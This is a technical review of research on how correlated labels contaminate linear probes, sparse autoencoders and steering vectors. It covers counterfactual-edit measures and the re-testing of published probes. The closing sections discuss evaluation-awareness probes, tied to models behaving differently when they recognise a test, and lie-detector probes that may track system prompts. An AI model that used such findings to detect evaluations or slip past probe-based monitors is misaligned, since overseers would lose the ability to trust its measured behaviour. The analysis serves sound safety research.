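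Mueller and colleagues suggest that, with the best method, spurious correlations may not be a concern unless they are nearly perfect. This seems too optimistic for probes. Among the surgeons and nurses in BiasBios, gender and occupation have a correlation of 0.76, within the range where the probes got worse. Negation and negative sentiment in Klein's Amazon reviews have a correlation of only about 0.34. Because the experiment set the correlations by hand, it can show what a correlation of 0.9 does to a probe but not how often real datasets contain one. It also correlated only one pair of concepts at a time, in sentences from a narrow grammar, whereas real texts differ in many ways at once.

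### Sparse autoencoders

Mueller and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, which Tiwari and colleagues used to examine a truth probe. The probes scored higher than the autoencoders, usually by a wide margin, until the correlation reached 0.9, even though autoencoders train without labels and so might be less affected by correlated ones. Labelled data were therefore useful even when moderately correlated, provided that the user already knew which concept to look for.

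The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because a probe combines every entry of the activation while the measure uses only one autoencoder feature per concept value. The autoencoders tended to split a concept across many features, most of which responded to only one concept. For most autoencoder designs, a probe on about ten features recovered most of the performance of a probe on the full activation.

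One design, the sparse shift autoencoder, stayed stable across the whole range of correlations. It trains on the difference between the activations of two sentences instead of on single activations. If both sentences are about science and only one is positive, subtracting their activations cancels the science component and leaves the sentiment.

Subtraction alone would not separate the concepts, because the researchers drew the pairs at random, and across random pairs a change in domain is as strongly correlated with a change in sentiment as the labels are with each other. They therefore also penalise the autoencoder for using many features to describe a difference. A pair that differs only in sentiment needs one feature if sentiment has its own, but usually two if the features mix sentiment with domain. With the penalty, pairs that differ in a single concept push the autoencoder towards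 separate features.

This explanation fails when the correlation is 1.0, because no pair then differs in only one of the two concepts. Mueller and colleagues note that one cannot expect a method to separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, yet they report stable results at that level.

The researchers aimed for the closest match to each intended correlation, so the actual correlations at the settings labeled 0.9 and 1.0 may both have been lower. They describe sentiment as evenly distributed among the non-science sentences, and in that case the coefficient cannot exceed about 0.82, even if every science sentence is positive. The sparse shift autoencoders also used the model's last layer, while the other methods used a middle one, and the researchers acknowledge this difference as a confound.

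### Steering one concept moves others

Mueller and colleagues tested whether a feature that detects a single concept also steers only that concept. For each concept value, they set the best-matching autoencoder feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then measured the effect on every concept using probes on the model's final layer that were trained on uncorrelated sentences. A feature's selectivity is the size of its effect on its own concept value divided by the summed sizes of its effects on the values of other concepts. The table gives the averages for autoencoders trained at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9.

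| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the simplest design) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K (keeps only the largest features) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Every average is below 1, so the unintended effects usually added up to more than the intended one. Individual side effects could still be fairly small. A sentiment feature can affect eight values of the other three concepts, so at a selectivity of 0.3 the average side effect is about 40% of the intended effect. A few features had much higher selectivities, up to 1.29.

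Higher correlation in the training data did not consistently make steering less selective. For the Top-K autoencoder, selectivity fell in Pythia and rose in Gemma. Much of the spillover was present even at a correlation of 0.1, so the labelled data are unlikely to be the main cause. Interactions between features do not explain it either, because steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The spillover could come from overlap between the model's own directions, or from what later layers do with a changed activation. The experiment steered autoencoder features rather than probe directions, but the same caution about attributing spillover to the labelled data applies to probes.

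### Fine-tuning on a shortcut

In the experiments described so far, the correlated data affected only the probe or the autoencoder. Fine-tuning a model on correlated data can change the model itself, and its directions for the target and the nuisance might come to overlap. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) looked for this overlap in two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B.

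Singh fine-tuned both models to classify the sentiment of sentences from SST-2, a standard dataset, after adding an artificial cue to up to 99% of the training sentences. In one version, the cue was capitalization, with negative sentences in upper case and positive ones in lower case. In the other, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". At regular intervals during fine-tuning, Singh trained one probe for sentiment and one for the cue at every layer, and computed the absolute cosine between their weights.

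When capitalization was the cue at 99% correlation, accuracy on sentences without the cue was only 49.0% for Llama and 60.2% for Gemma, compared with 93.2% and 91.8% after fine-tuning on unaltered sentences. With the speaker prefix, Gemma scored 84.2%. In separate runs on a larger training set, the final cosine between the sentiment and cue probes was 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma with capitalization, but below 0.01 for both with the prefix. A probe could still detect the prefix almost perfectly. Singh concludes that a cue harms the model when its direction aligns with the task's, not merely when a probe can detect it.

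These experiments are weak evidence for the idea, though it is plausible. The main results come from one random seed, and the plots meant to confirm them label the variation between seeds "illustrative". Each sentiment probe was trained and tested on only 100 examples. Half of them carried the cue, and if they followed the same rule as the training sentences, the probing data were themselves correlated. The plots of training show cosines of roughly 0.09 to 0.15 for the prefix, far above the final values in the text. They also show that the capitalization cosine barely changes (about 0.26 to 0.28 for Llama), so fine-tuning may not have produced much of the alignment.

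Singh then fine-tuned with a penalty on alignment. When capitalization was the cue, accuracy on cue-free sentences rose in both models. In a third task, where the cue was word overlap between MultiNLI sentences, accuracy on a balanced test set also rose in both models. All four gains were exactly 10.0 percentage points. With 2,000 test examples, each accuracy has a sampling error of about one point, so four identical gains would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Singh does not explain them. The plotted cosines for word overlap were also about as low as those for the speaker prefix, where the penalty did not help. This weakens the claim that the cosine predicts when the penalty will help.

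Even with better data, a low cosine between two probes would not establish that the model represents the attributes separately, because each probe's weights partly correct for the other attribute, which can hide an overlap. For example, in the additive model with balanced, uncorrelated labels, an overlap of 0.5 and noise of σ² = 0.22, the discriminants for the two attributes are almost exactly orthogonal. The cosine between the differences of means on the same data is 0.5, the true overlap.

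## Tests that edit the correlated attribute in the text

Changing only the gender in a biography helps show whether a "surgeon" score responds to gender itself or to something else that differs between the men and women in the sample.

In a preprint, Klein ran this test on two language models, with four combinations of target and nuisance and 70 ways of estimating each direction. The idea comes from psychology, where Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued in 1959 that a measure needs both convergent validity, meaning it agrees with other measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity, meaning it does not merely track a different trait. Most surgeons in BiasBios are men, so a surgeon score with discriminant validity can still be higher for men on average, but it should not depend on gender once the occupation is fixed.

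### Measuring the response to an edit

Klein's main measure is CF_N, the average effect of a nuisance edit as a share of the gap between the target classes:

CF_N = mean of a·(s(x′) − s(x)), divided by Δ_T

x is the original text, x′ is the edited text and s is the score. The sign a is +1 if the edit changes the nuisance to the value that accompanies the target in training (male, for surgeons) and −1 if the edit does the reverse. Δ_T is the average score of examples with the target minus the average score of those without it, in a pool where target and nuisance are uncorrelated. A CF_N of 0 means no net shift, and a CF_N of 1 means that editing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target class.

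For example, suppose surgeons average 3 and nurses −1, so Δ_T is 4, and take four edits:

| Edit | Score before | Score after | Change towards "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeon to male | 2.6 | 3.8 | +1.2 |
| Male surgeon to female | 3.2 | 2.4 | +0.8 |
| Female nurse to male | −1.5 | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| Male nurse to female | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The average change is 0.6, so CF_N is 0.6/4 = 0.15. The change from the last edit had the opposite sign from the others and partly cancelled them. Klein therefore also reports |CF_N|, which ignores the signs and is 0.8/4 = 0.20 here.

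Two further measures need nuisance labels but no edits. The first is the leakage measure from the first section, which as a formula is

Leak = ½ (|A₁ − 0.5| + |A₀ − 0.5|)

A₁ is the score's AUROC for ranking men above women among surgeons, and A₀ is the same AUROC among nurses. The second measure is conflict AUROC, which is the AUROC for the target among examples whose target and attribute labels differ. In BiasBios, it is the probability that a randomly chosen female surgeon scores above a randomly chosen male nurse.

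These measures can give very different results for the same score. The table shows them for noiseless scores like those in the first section, with the ordinary AUROC computed at BiasBios rates.

| Score | Ordinary AUROC | Conflict AUROC | Leak | CF_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T + 0.01N | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| T + 0.5N | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| T + 1.5N | 0.986 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

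Conflict AUROC misses a moderate leak if the target still dominates the ranking. When there is no noise, Leak reaches its maximum for even a trace of gender, because it depends on the order of the scores and not the distances between them. Only CF_N measures the size of the effect. A high conflict AUROC also doesn't prove that a score is valid because, as Klein points out, the score −N ranks every female surgeon above every male nurse without using occupation.

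### Reviews, biographies and their edits

In the first setting, people wrote the edits. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers real restaurant reviews and asked them to change one aspect of the experience (food, service, ambiance or noise) while keeping everything else the same. In the paper's example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". This turned 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each aspect of each text as positive, negative or unclear, and the majority label matched the goal of the edit 99% of the time.

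Abraham and colleagues built the dataset to evaluate methods that estimate how much a concept affects a classifier's output. Most of the methods, including one based on concept directions, did worse than a simple baseline that finds another real review with the desired labels and compares the classifier's outputs on the two. Klein instead uses the edits to test whether changing the sentiment about food, the nuisance, changes the score for sentiment about service, the target.

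For BiasBios, the language model gpt-oss-120b swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in biographies of surgeons and nurses. For the other two settings, it edited short Amazon reviews in which the target was negative sentiment. The nuisance was negation in one setting and first person, meaning that the writer refers to themselves, in the other. The model generated replacement phrases, such as "fails" for "doesn't work" or "I received" for "Received", and a program inserted them without changing the rest of the text. A check against word lists then confirmed that the nuisance had changed.

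Two language models judged every edit, one from the Qwen family and gpt-oss-120b itself. Each received the two texts in random order, without being told which was the original or what should have changed. An edit counted only if both judges found that the target had stayed the same, the nuisance had changed, nothing else major had changed in meaning, and the text was no less fluent. For Amazon, the word list determined whether the nuisance had changed, and both judges also had to find the opinion equally strong.

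| Target | Nuisance | Edits judged | Accepted by both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service sentiment (CEBaB) | Food sentiment | 210 | 41% |
| Surgeon or nurse (BiasBios) | Gender | 1,561 | 93% |
| Negative sentiment (Amazon) | Negation | 1,427 | 58% |
| Negative sentiment (Amazon) | First person | 1,083 | 68% |

Any edit can change a score slightly, so Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and should change neither attribute. Their median |CF_N| was only 0.01 to 0.06.

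Klein used two frozen models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. At seven depths in each model, Klein averaged the activations over the text's tokens and fitted ten extractors, Klein's term for methods that turn an activation into a concept score. The ten were one difference of means, five logistic regressions with different penalties, and four versions of partial least squares. Across the seven depths, this gives 70 extractors per model and setting, none of which uses nuisance labels. Klein trained each extractor on three samples of 2,000 texts at each of three agreement rates, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

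### Equal accuracy, unequal sensitivity

The comparison at an agreement rate of 0.9 includes only extractors that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Klein calls an extractor equivalent to the best if a 90% confidence interval for the difference in their AUROCs lies entirely within 0.01 of zero. The test data have the same agreement rate as the training data, as they would in ordinary practice.

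| Target and nuisance | Model | Best AUROC | Equivalent extractors | Their CF_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | Qwen | 0.966 | 9 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| Service and food | Gemma | 0.979 | 8 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | Qwen | 0.998 | 65 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Occupation and gender | Gemma | 0.998 | 61 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Sentiment and negation | Qwen | 0.992 | 45 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
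| Sentiment and negation | Gemma | 0.994 | 60 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Sentiment and first person | Qwen | 0.993 | 27 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Sentiment and first person | Gemma | 0.994 | 49 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

The restaurant result is the most serious. For the worst of the nine equivalent extractors in Qwen, rewriting what a review says about the food moves the service score 83% of the way from one service class to the other. Conflict AUROC, which confirms the problem without any edits, measures how often a review with good service and bad food gets a higher service score than one with bad service and good food. Among the extractors whose overall AUROC is within 0.01 of the best, conflict AUROC ranges from 0.44 to 0.69, so some of them rank these pairs correctly less often than chance.

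On BiasBios, almost every extractor has the same near-perfect AUROC, so accuracy is no basis for choosing among them, but the most sensitive responds to gender more than four times as much as the least sensitive. The spread was even wider when Klein used Qwen's activation at the last token instead of averaging over tokens. CF_N then ranged from 0.10 to 0.74 among the near-best extractors.

These values are below the 0.8 that the additive model predicts for a difference of means when the two vectors have equal length and are at right angles. Most of the extractors are classifiers, which leak less than a difference of means when the target is easy to decode, and gender may also move the activations less than occupation does. The leakage also seems to change with the agreement rate as a classifier's does. In Qwen at a rate of 0.7, the near-best extractors on BiasBios had a CF_N of at most 0.14,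 a third of the maximum at a rate of 0.9. The linear discriminant's leakage falls by a similar proportion, from 0.40 to 0.12, at the middle noise level in the earlier table. On CEBaB, CF_N still ranged from 0.15 to 0.54 at a rate of 0.7.

An extractor's accuracy can't be used to choose a probe with less leakage, because the correlation between the two changes sign across datasets. For service and food, the rank correlation between AUROC and CF_N is as low as −0.61, so more accurate extractors are usually less sensitive to food. On BiasBios it reaches +0.38, so more accurate extractors tend to respond more to gender. These correlations are rough descriptions because many of the extractors are variants of one another.

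Checking that the score responds to the target doesn't reveal contamination either. CEBaB also has edits that flip only the service sentiment. These edits moved every near-best extractor's score by 0.84 to 1.19 times the class gap, whether the extractor was sensitive to food or barely responded to it.

### Negation and first person

In the original Amazon reviews, negation is correlated with negative sentiment but first person is not. Comparing these two nuisances therefore tests whether a probe relies on a nuisance because the model learned a natural association. If so, only negation should leak.

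Klein resampled the reviews to force both first person and negation to an agreement rate of 0.9. Among extractors within 0.05 of the best AUROC, the median CF_N was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. So a correlation that existed only in the training sample was enough to make probes respond to first-person words. Assembling labelled examples from different sources can accidentally contaminate a direction in the same way, even when the two attributes are unrelated in ordinary text.

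The medians probably exaggerate the difference between the two nuisances. With balanced training, CF_N was near zero for first person but slightly negative for negation. From those baselines, the training correlation raised CF_N by 0.11 to 0.16 for first person and by 0.09 to 0.11 for negation. First person leaked at least as much as negation, but not two or three times as much.

The negative starting point may come from the edits. Replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation but also makes the complaint harsher, which raises the negative-sentiment score. This increase would also hide some of the leakage at 0.9, because leakage lowers the score when a negation is removed.

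### Balanced training and overlap

When Klein trained on balanced data, most of the systematic shift disappeared. On BiasBios and both Amazon settings, CF_N for the near-best extractors stayed within 0.08 of zero. The texts and the model were unchanged, so the shift at 0.9 came mainly from the correlation in the training sample.

On CEBaB, service scores still responded to food edits. In Qwen, the near-best extractors had a CF_N of 0.02 to 0.28. The median |CF_N| was 0.25 while the median signed value was 0.07, so food edits moved individual service scores noticeably, but in both directions.

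The likely cause is overlap between the food and service directions, which balancing the labels cannot remove. Klein measured the food direction as the average activation difference between good-food and bad-food reviews with the same service label. Its cosine with the service direction was 0.65 to 0.83. A large overlap is plausible here, since people praise both good food and good service, often in the same words. The measured geometry also predicted how sensitive the difference of means was to food after balanced training, with an average error of 0.11.

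The near-best extractors had a CF_N well below the cosine, probably because service sentiment was easy enough to decode that logistic regression could correct part of the overlap. The edits complicate this explanation, as discussed below.

### Choosing a less sensitive probe

Someone who has labels for the nuisance attribute can use them to choose between probes without editing any text. Klein compared rules for selecting an extractor on a development set separate from the training and test data. The usual rule is to pick the extractor with the highest AUROC. The alternatives are to pick the one with the highest conflict AUROC or the lowest leakage among extractors within 0.01 of the best AUROC.

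Klein also added 35 nuisance-erased probes. To make one for BiasBios, Klein computed the average difference in activations between men and women among surgeons, and again among nurses. Klein then removed the component of every activation along those two differences and fit a logistic regression to what was left.

The table gives CF_N at an agreement rate of 0.9, with the change in AUROC in parentheses.

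| Setting | Model | Highest AUROC | Highest conflict AUROC | Lowest leakage | Highest conflict AUROC, with erased probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 (−0.012) | 0.50 (−0.013) | 0.34 (−0.007) |
| Service and food | Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 (−0.005) | 0.27 (−0.004) | 0.11 (−0.004) |
| Occupation and gender | Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 (−0.001) | 0.09 (−0.004) | 0.03 (−0.002) |
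| Occupation and gender | Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 (−0.002) | 0.12 (−0.006) | 0.02 (−0.002) |
| Sentiment and negation | Qwen | 0.04 | 0.04 (0.000) | 0.07 (−0.007) | 0.00 (0.000) |
| Sentiment and negation | Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 (0.000) | 0.06 (−0.004) | 0.00 (−0.001) |
| Sentiment and first person | Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 (−0.002) | 0.11 (−0.002) | 0.07 (−0.002) |
| Sentiment and first person | Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.002) | 0.08 (−0.007) | 0.04 (−0.003) |

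Choosing by conflict AUROC reduced sensitivity wherever the usual choice had a problem, but left more than half of the leakage. A selection rule can do no better than the best available extractor, and all 70 standard extractors learned from the same correlated sample. The leakage rule is less reliable, since it made negation slightly worse. When the erased probes were available, choosing by conflict AUROC always yielded one of them, and CF_N fell in every setting, model and training sample.

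The losses in accuracy are small and may be overstated. Klein measured them on test data with the same correlation as the training data, where a score gains accuracy by using the nuisance attribute. The contaminated score would therefore also lose some of this AUROC on uncorrelated data.

Erasing the nuisance still left a CF_N of 0.34 for service and food in Qwen. One possible reason is that counterexamples are scarce. In a balanced sample of 2,000 with an agreement rate of 0.9, only 100 reviews combine good service with bad food and only 100 combine the reverse, so the estimated food differences are noisy. Food sentiment may also occupy more than the two directions that the method removes.

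The drawbacks were larger in a fifth setting, which Klein reports in an appendix. The target was whether an online comment was toxic, and the nuisance was whether it mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. At an agreement rate of 0.9, the most accurate scores usually ranked harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. With activations read at the last token, choosing by conflict AUROC cut CF_N from 0.67 to 0.09 but lowered AUROC by 0.156. The edit results are weak evidence because the judges rejected most of the edits. Swapping one group for another often changes what a comment claims. For instance, changing "gay" to "straight" in "The baker discriminated against the gay couple" changes the accusation.

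### A milder result from generated sentences

Mueller and colleagues' probes held steady up to a correlation of 0.5, which seems to be a milder effect than Klein found. The concepts in Mueller and colleagues' test sentences are uncorrelated, which makes their test stricter in this respect than the AUROC in Klein's comparison, so a lenient test set does not explain the difference.

The results disagree partly because Klein uses agreement rates and Mueller and colleagues use correlation coefficients. For balanced labels, Klein's agreement rates of 0.7 and 0.9 equal correlation coefficients of 0.4 and 0.8. Mueller and colleagues also found that probes get worse between 0.5 and 0.9, which includes Klein's 0.8. They found that probes were stable at correlations around 0.4, but Klein found a CF_N of up to 0.54 there for service and food.

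Their measure explains more of it, because the measure hardly responds to moderate leakage. In the additive model, a CF_N of 0.22 (the value for the usual choice on BiasBios in Qwen) lowers the score's correlation with its target by only about 2%, and a CF_N of 0.42 lowers it by only about 8%.

Mueller and colleagues also checked that each binary probe predicted its own concept almost perfectly and every other concept at chance. This check can miss leakage, because accuracy depends only on which side of the cut-off each score falls. For example, a probe might compute the score T + 0.5N, where T and N are 1 if the target and the nuisance are present and 0 if not, and use a cut-off of 0.75. It classifies every example correctly by target, so on uncorrelated data its predictions match the nuisance half of the time, but its score still changes by 0.5 whenever the nuisance changes.

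The target may also be easier to decode in their generated sentences than in real reviews. The two papers are therefore compatible. A probe trained on moderately correlated data can still classify examples well, but its scores may partly reflect the correlated attribute, which matters when someone uses them as measurements or to compare individual texts.

### How far to trust the edits

CF_N depends on the quality of the edits. Klein asked two more language models to read 100 accepted Amazon edits. They judged that 12% to 22% of the negation edits had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text. The rate was highest for edits that added a negation, at 24% to 28%, usually because the edit had replaced a strong word with a weak negated one, such as "one-of-a-kind" with "not ordinary". The rate for first-person edits was 2% to 14%.

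In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. When they asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text, it nearly always corrected the typos as well, so comparing the original with the rewrite mixes the effects of sentiment and spelling. They instead rewrite the text twice, first to the opposite sentiment and then back, and compare the two rewrites. Both have corrected spelling, so its effect cancels.

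Klein doesn't rewrite twice, but editing in both directions gives some of the same protection. Suppose every edit raises the score by b, whether it adds or removes the nuisance. Additions then overstate the nuisance's effect by b and removals understate it by b, so the error cancels in the average if there are equal numbers of each. First person had fewer additions than removals, so the error would not cancel completely there, but Klein also compared the two directions separately. At an agreement rate of 0.9, the two directions gave almost the same ranking of extractors.

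Neither approach corrects for edits that change the strength of an opinion. In a negative review, removing a negation tends to make the complaint stronger and adding one tends to make it weaker, so the errors shift CF_N in the same direction and add up. Reber and colleagues prove that their method works if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, but these changes do. The small CF_N values for negation are therefore the least certain in the study.

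The judges are another weak point. Cohen's kappa for their agreement on which nuisance edits to accept ranged from 0.18 for negation to 0.55 for BiasBios, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The Qwen judge was much stricter. The judge gpt-oss-120b also wrote the BiasBios and Amazon edits. It accepted 90% of its own negation edits, while Qwen accepted 61%, but it also accepted more of the human edits in CEBaB, so the gap is not clear evidence of bias towards its own edits.

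Klein tested the judges by planting known errors in 50 accepted edits of each kind. Reversed opinions got past both judges at most 8% of the time, and changes in the strength of an opinion did so 16% to 18% of the time. On CEBaB, which has human labels, filtering raised the share of correct pairs from 83% to 94%, but the judges also rejected half of the correct pairs.

The filter affects the size of the CEBaB results. The near-best extractors in Qwen have a CF_N of 0.61 to 1.15 with all 210 edits and 0.46 to 0.89 with the 86 accepted edits. The ranking of extractors and the benefit of selecting by conflict AUROC hold under every filter, so these conclusions are more reliable than any particular value of CF_N.

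Abraham and colleagues found that many of their workers had to rewrite a large part of the review to make the requested change. A placebo that swaps a few synonyms is a much smaller edit, so it sets too low a baseline for CEBaB. Some of the response to food after balanced training may reflect the amount of rewriting rather than overlap.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object more generally that human-written counterfactuals only approximate the text that would have existed under a different concept value. They write down a causal model of the concepts, change one concept while keeping all the random inputs fixed, and have a language model generate both texts. Each pair is synthetic, but it is an exact counterfactual pair under that process. A leakage test using this method would need some care, because changing the nuisance could also change the target if the target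 depends on it in the causal model.

Even a perfect edit tests only the nuisance the researcher thought of. A surgeon score that stays the same when pronouns and first names are swapped could still depend on seniority or on the style of a hospital's website. It could also depend on gender through cues the edit didn't change. Biographies in BiasBios reveal gender even without names, pronouns and titles, so a biography with swapped pronouns may still contain traces of the original gender. In that case, CF_N would understate how much the score depends on gender.

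## Published probes and steering vectors re-tested for confounds

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers set the agreement rate themselves. Published probes often rely on datasets assembled for another purpose, where the target and a nuisance can match in every example without anyone planning it. Several researchers have since re-tested such probes and steering vectors to try to separate the two attributes.

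### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety testing because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Much of the evidence comes from linear probes that separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. But benchmark questions also have a rigid layout, often with lettered options, which users' messages rarely have. The agreement rate between the target, context (evaluation or deployment), and the nuisance, format (benchmark or casual), is therefore close to 1.

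Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed the two attributes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test knowledge, science and arithmetic, and the user messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. For the other two cells, Devbunova had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite ShareGPT messages as benchmark questions, and took the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset that tests reasoning about conversations. Devbunova trained a "standard" probe on only the ordinary benchmark questions and user messages, and a "paired" probe on all four cells. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

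| Prompts | Intended context | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of dialogues | Evaluation | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | Deployment | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | ShareGPT | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's predictions tracked the format in both cells where format and context disagree. Length does not explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two training sets. DeepSeek's writing style does not explain it either, because when DeepSeek rewrote messages in an academic tone without the benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. The 94.5% figure does depend on careful rewriting, since it was 55% to 70% before Devbunova removed filled-in answers from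 some of the rewrites.

These numbers don't measure how much the model represents about context. Suppose activations follow the additive model and the format vector is k times as long as the context vector. With an agreement rate of 1, the difference of means includes both vectors in full. A rewritten user message then scores k², an evaluation prompt in casual format scores 1, and the midpoint cut-off is (1 + k²)/2. If k is greater than 1, the rewritten message falls on the evaluation side and the casual evaluation prompt on the deployment side. With little noise, the result would be close to 100% and 0% whether the model's context vector were absent or only somewhat shorter than its format vector. Devbunova accordingly does not claim that the model lacks evaluation awareness.

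The labels of the two added cells are also debatable. A user's question with four lettered options and no other text looks like a test, so a model could reasonably classify it as one. The opening line of a dialogue, without MuTual's question about it, has little to identify it as a test. Devbunova describes this cell as an approximation.

### Context or source?

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept, but it may instead have learned which dataset each prompt came from. Both deployment cells come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation cell does, so whether a prompt came from ShareGPT perfectly predicts its context label. Devbunova tested the probe on a random fifth of the same pool, where this correlation holds as well as it does in training.

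A linear probe can also reach high accuracy on all four cells just because they contain different kinds of text. A flat boundary can split four points in any way if they do not lie in one plane, and Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions. If the four cells form compact, distinct clusters, a probe can therefore learn any grouping of them, even a meaningless one that puts ordinary benchmark questions with ordinary user messages. Training a probe on that grouping would be a useful control. If its accuracy were still near 100%, the paired result would show only that the activations distinguish the four kinds of text.

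Devbunova's results on safety datasets somewhat favour the source explanation. The paired probe classified none of the 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although researchers wrote these harmful requests to test whether models refuse. If the model recognises them as tests, a probe for evaluation in general should have flagged at least some. A probe for "unlike ShareGPT" might flag none, because a bare request resembles a user's message. But the model may not recognise these requests as tests, so the result doesn't settle the question. Training on some sources and testing on others, with new datasets for both evaluation and deployment, would be more informative.

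The standard probe's failure does not depend on this dispute. If the probe had learned to recognise ShareGPT's subject matter, it would have classified the rewritten messages as deployment.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* controls for format in its training prompts but not in its test prompts. The sixteen training pairs use prompts of nearly the same form, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The test prompts are real user conversations from WildChat and questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the direction separates the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models, and a control with random directions suggests that this separation is not a generic property of the activations. But WildChat and MASK differ in many ways besides context, and a direction that overlaps with any of those differences could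 also score above 0.5. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC falls below 0.5, so the direction ranks the two datasets in the wrong order.

### Reasoning types

When each class comes from its own dataset, researchers sometimes try to subtract the nuisance from the activations statistically. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, did this for probes that predict which kind of reasoning a task requires. They gave the model Qwen3-14B 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks:

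- LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, which draws necessary conclusions from rules
- ARC-Challenge for induction, which generalises from observed patterns
- αNLI for abduction, which picks the best explanation of some observations

At layer 32 of 40, a logistic regression probe identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues then used ridge regression to predict the activations from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length. They subtracted these predictions from the activations and retrained the probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, and they conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

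The regression cannot support this conclusion, because source and label are the same variable. Sahoo and colleagues assigned each task's reasoning type according to its benchmark, so every LogiQA task is deductive and every deductive task is from LogiQA. In the two-class additive model, this means N = T in every example:

x = T·u + N·v + ε = T·(u + v) + ε

Regressing x on N gives a slope of u + v, and subtracting the fitted part leaves only the noise ε. If the model represented the target but not the source, v would be zero, the slope would be u, and the subtraction would again leave only ε. Accuracy falls to chance in both cases. With three classes, the regression subtracts each dataset's average, which removes every average difference between the datasets, including any that comes from reasoning.

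Even when the match is imperfect, the regression removes part of the target. With balanced labels, the slope on N is v + (2ρ − 1)u, because N partly predicts T and the regression attributes that part of T to N. The table shows how much of the occupation difference remains after regressing out gender.

| Agreement rate ρ | Average surgeon–nurse difference, 4ρ(1 − ρ) | Difference between male surgeons and female nurses, 2(1 − ρ) |
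|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At ρ = 0.9, nine tenths of the examples are male surgeons or female nurses, and the regression leaves these two groups only a fifth as far apart along u as before. Accuracy should therefore drop substantially even if the model represents occupation well. The average difference still points along u and has no gender component, so the regression can yield a clean direction when ρ is below 1.

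Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the source may have removed genuine signal, and they leave a regression on only option count and response length to future work. Their other tests of format are not very informative. When they kept only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options, the probe remained nearly perfect, so option count is not the main explanation. They also report that option count alone predicts the reasoning type with 33.3% accuracy. If αNLI has two options and the others four, as they describe, the accuracy should be 66.7%, because the count identifies every αNLI task and guessing gets half of the rest right. They do not explain the discrepancy.

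They present two further results as evidence that the model reasons in the same way on all three benchmarks. When they matched its written reasoning to descriptions of the three types, the best match agreed with the benchmark's label 42.5% of the time. They call this only slightly above chance, but the sampling error for 750 responses would be less than two percentage points. They also steered the model from one type towards another on at most fifteen tasks that it had got wrong. The model then solved 40.0% of them, compared with 31.7% for random directions, and five of the twenty random directions did at least as well as the real direction. With so few tasks, they could easily have missed a real effect.

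The original probe result is still unreliable, because a probe trained to predict the dataset's name also reached 100% accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues suggest comparing types of reasoning within a single benchmark, so that the source no longer coincides with the label.

### Lie detectors

Instructions can similarly confound probes for lying. The training data often consist of honest answers given under one system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) and dishonest answers given under another. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out that the system prompt alone predicts the label for several published probes.

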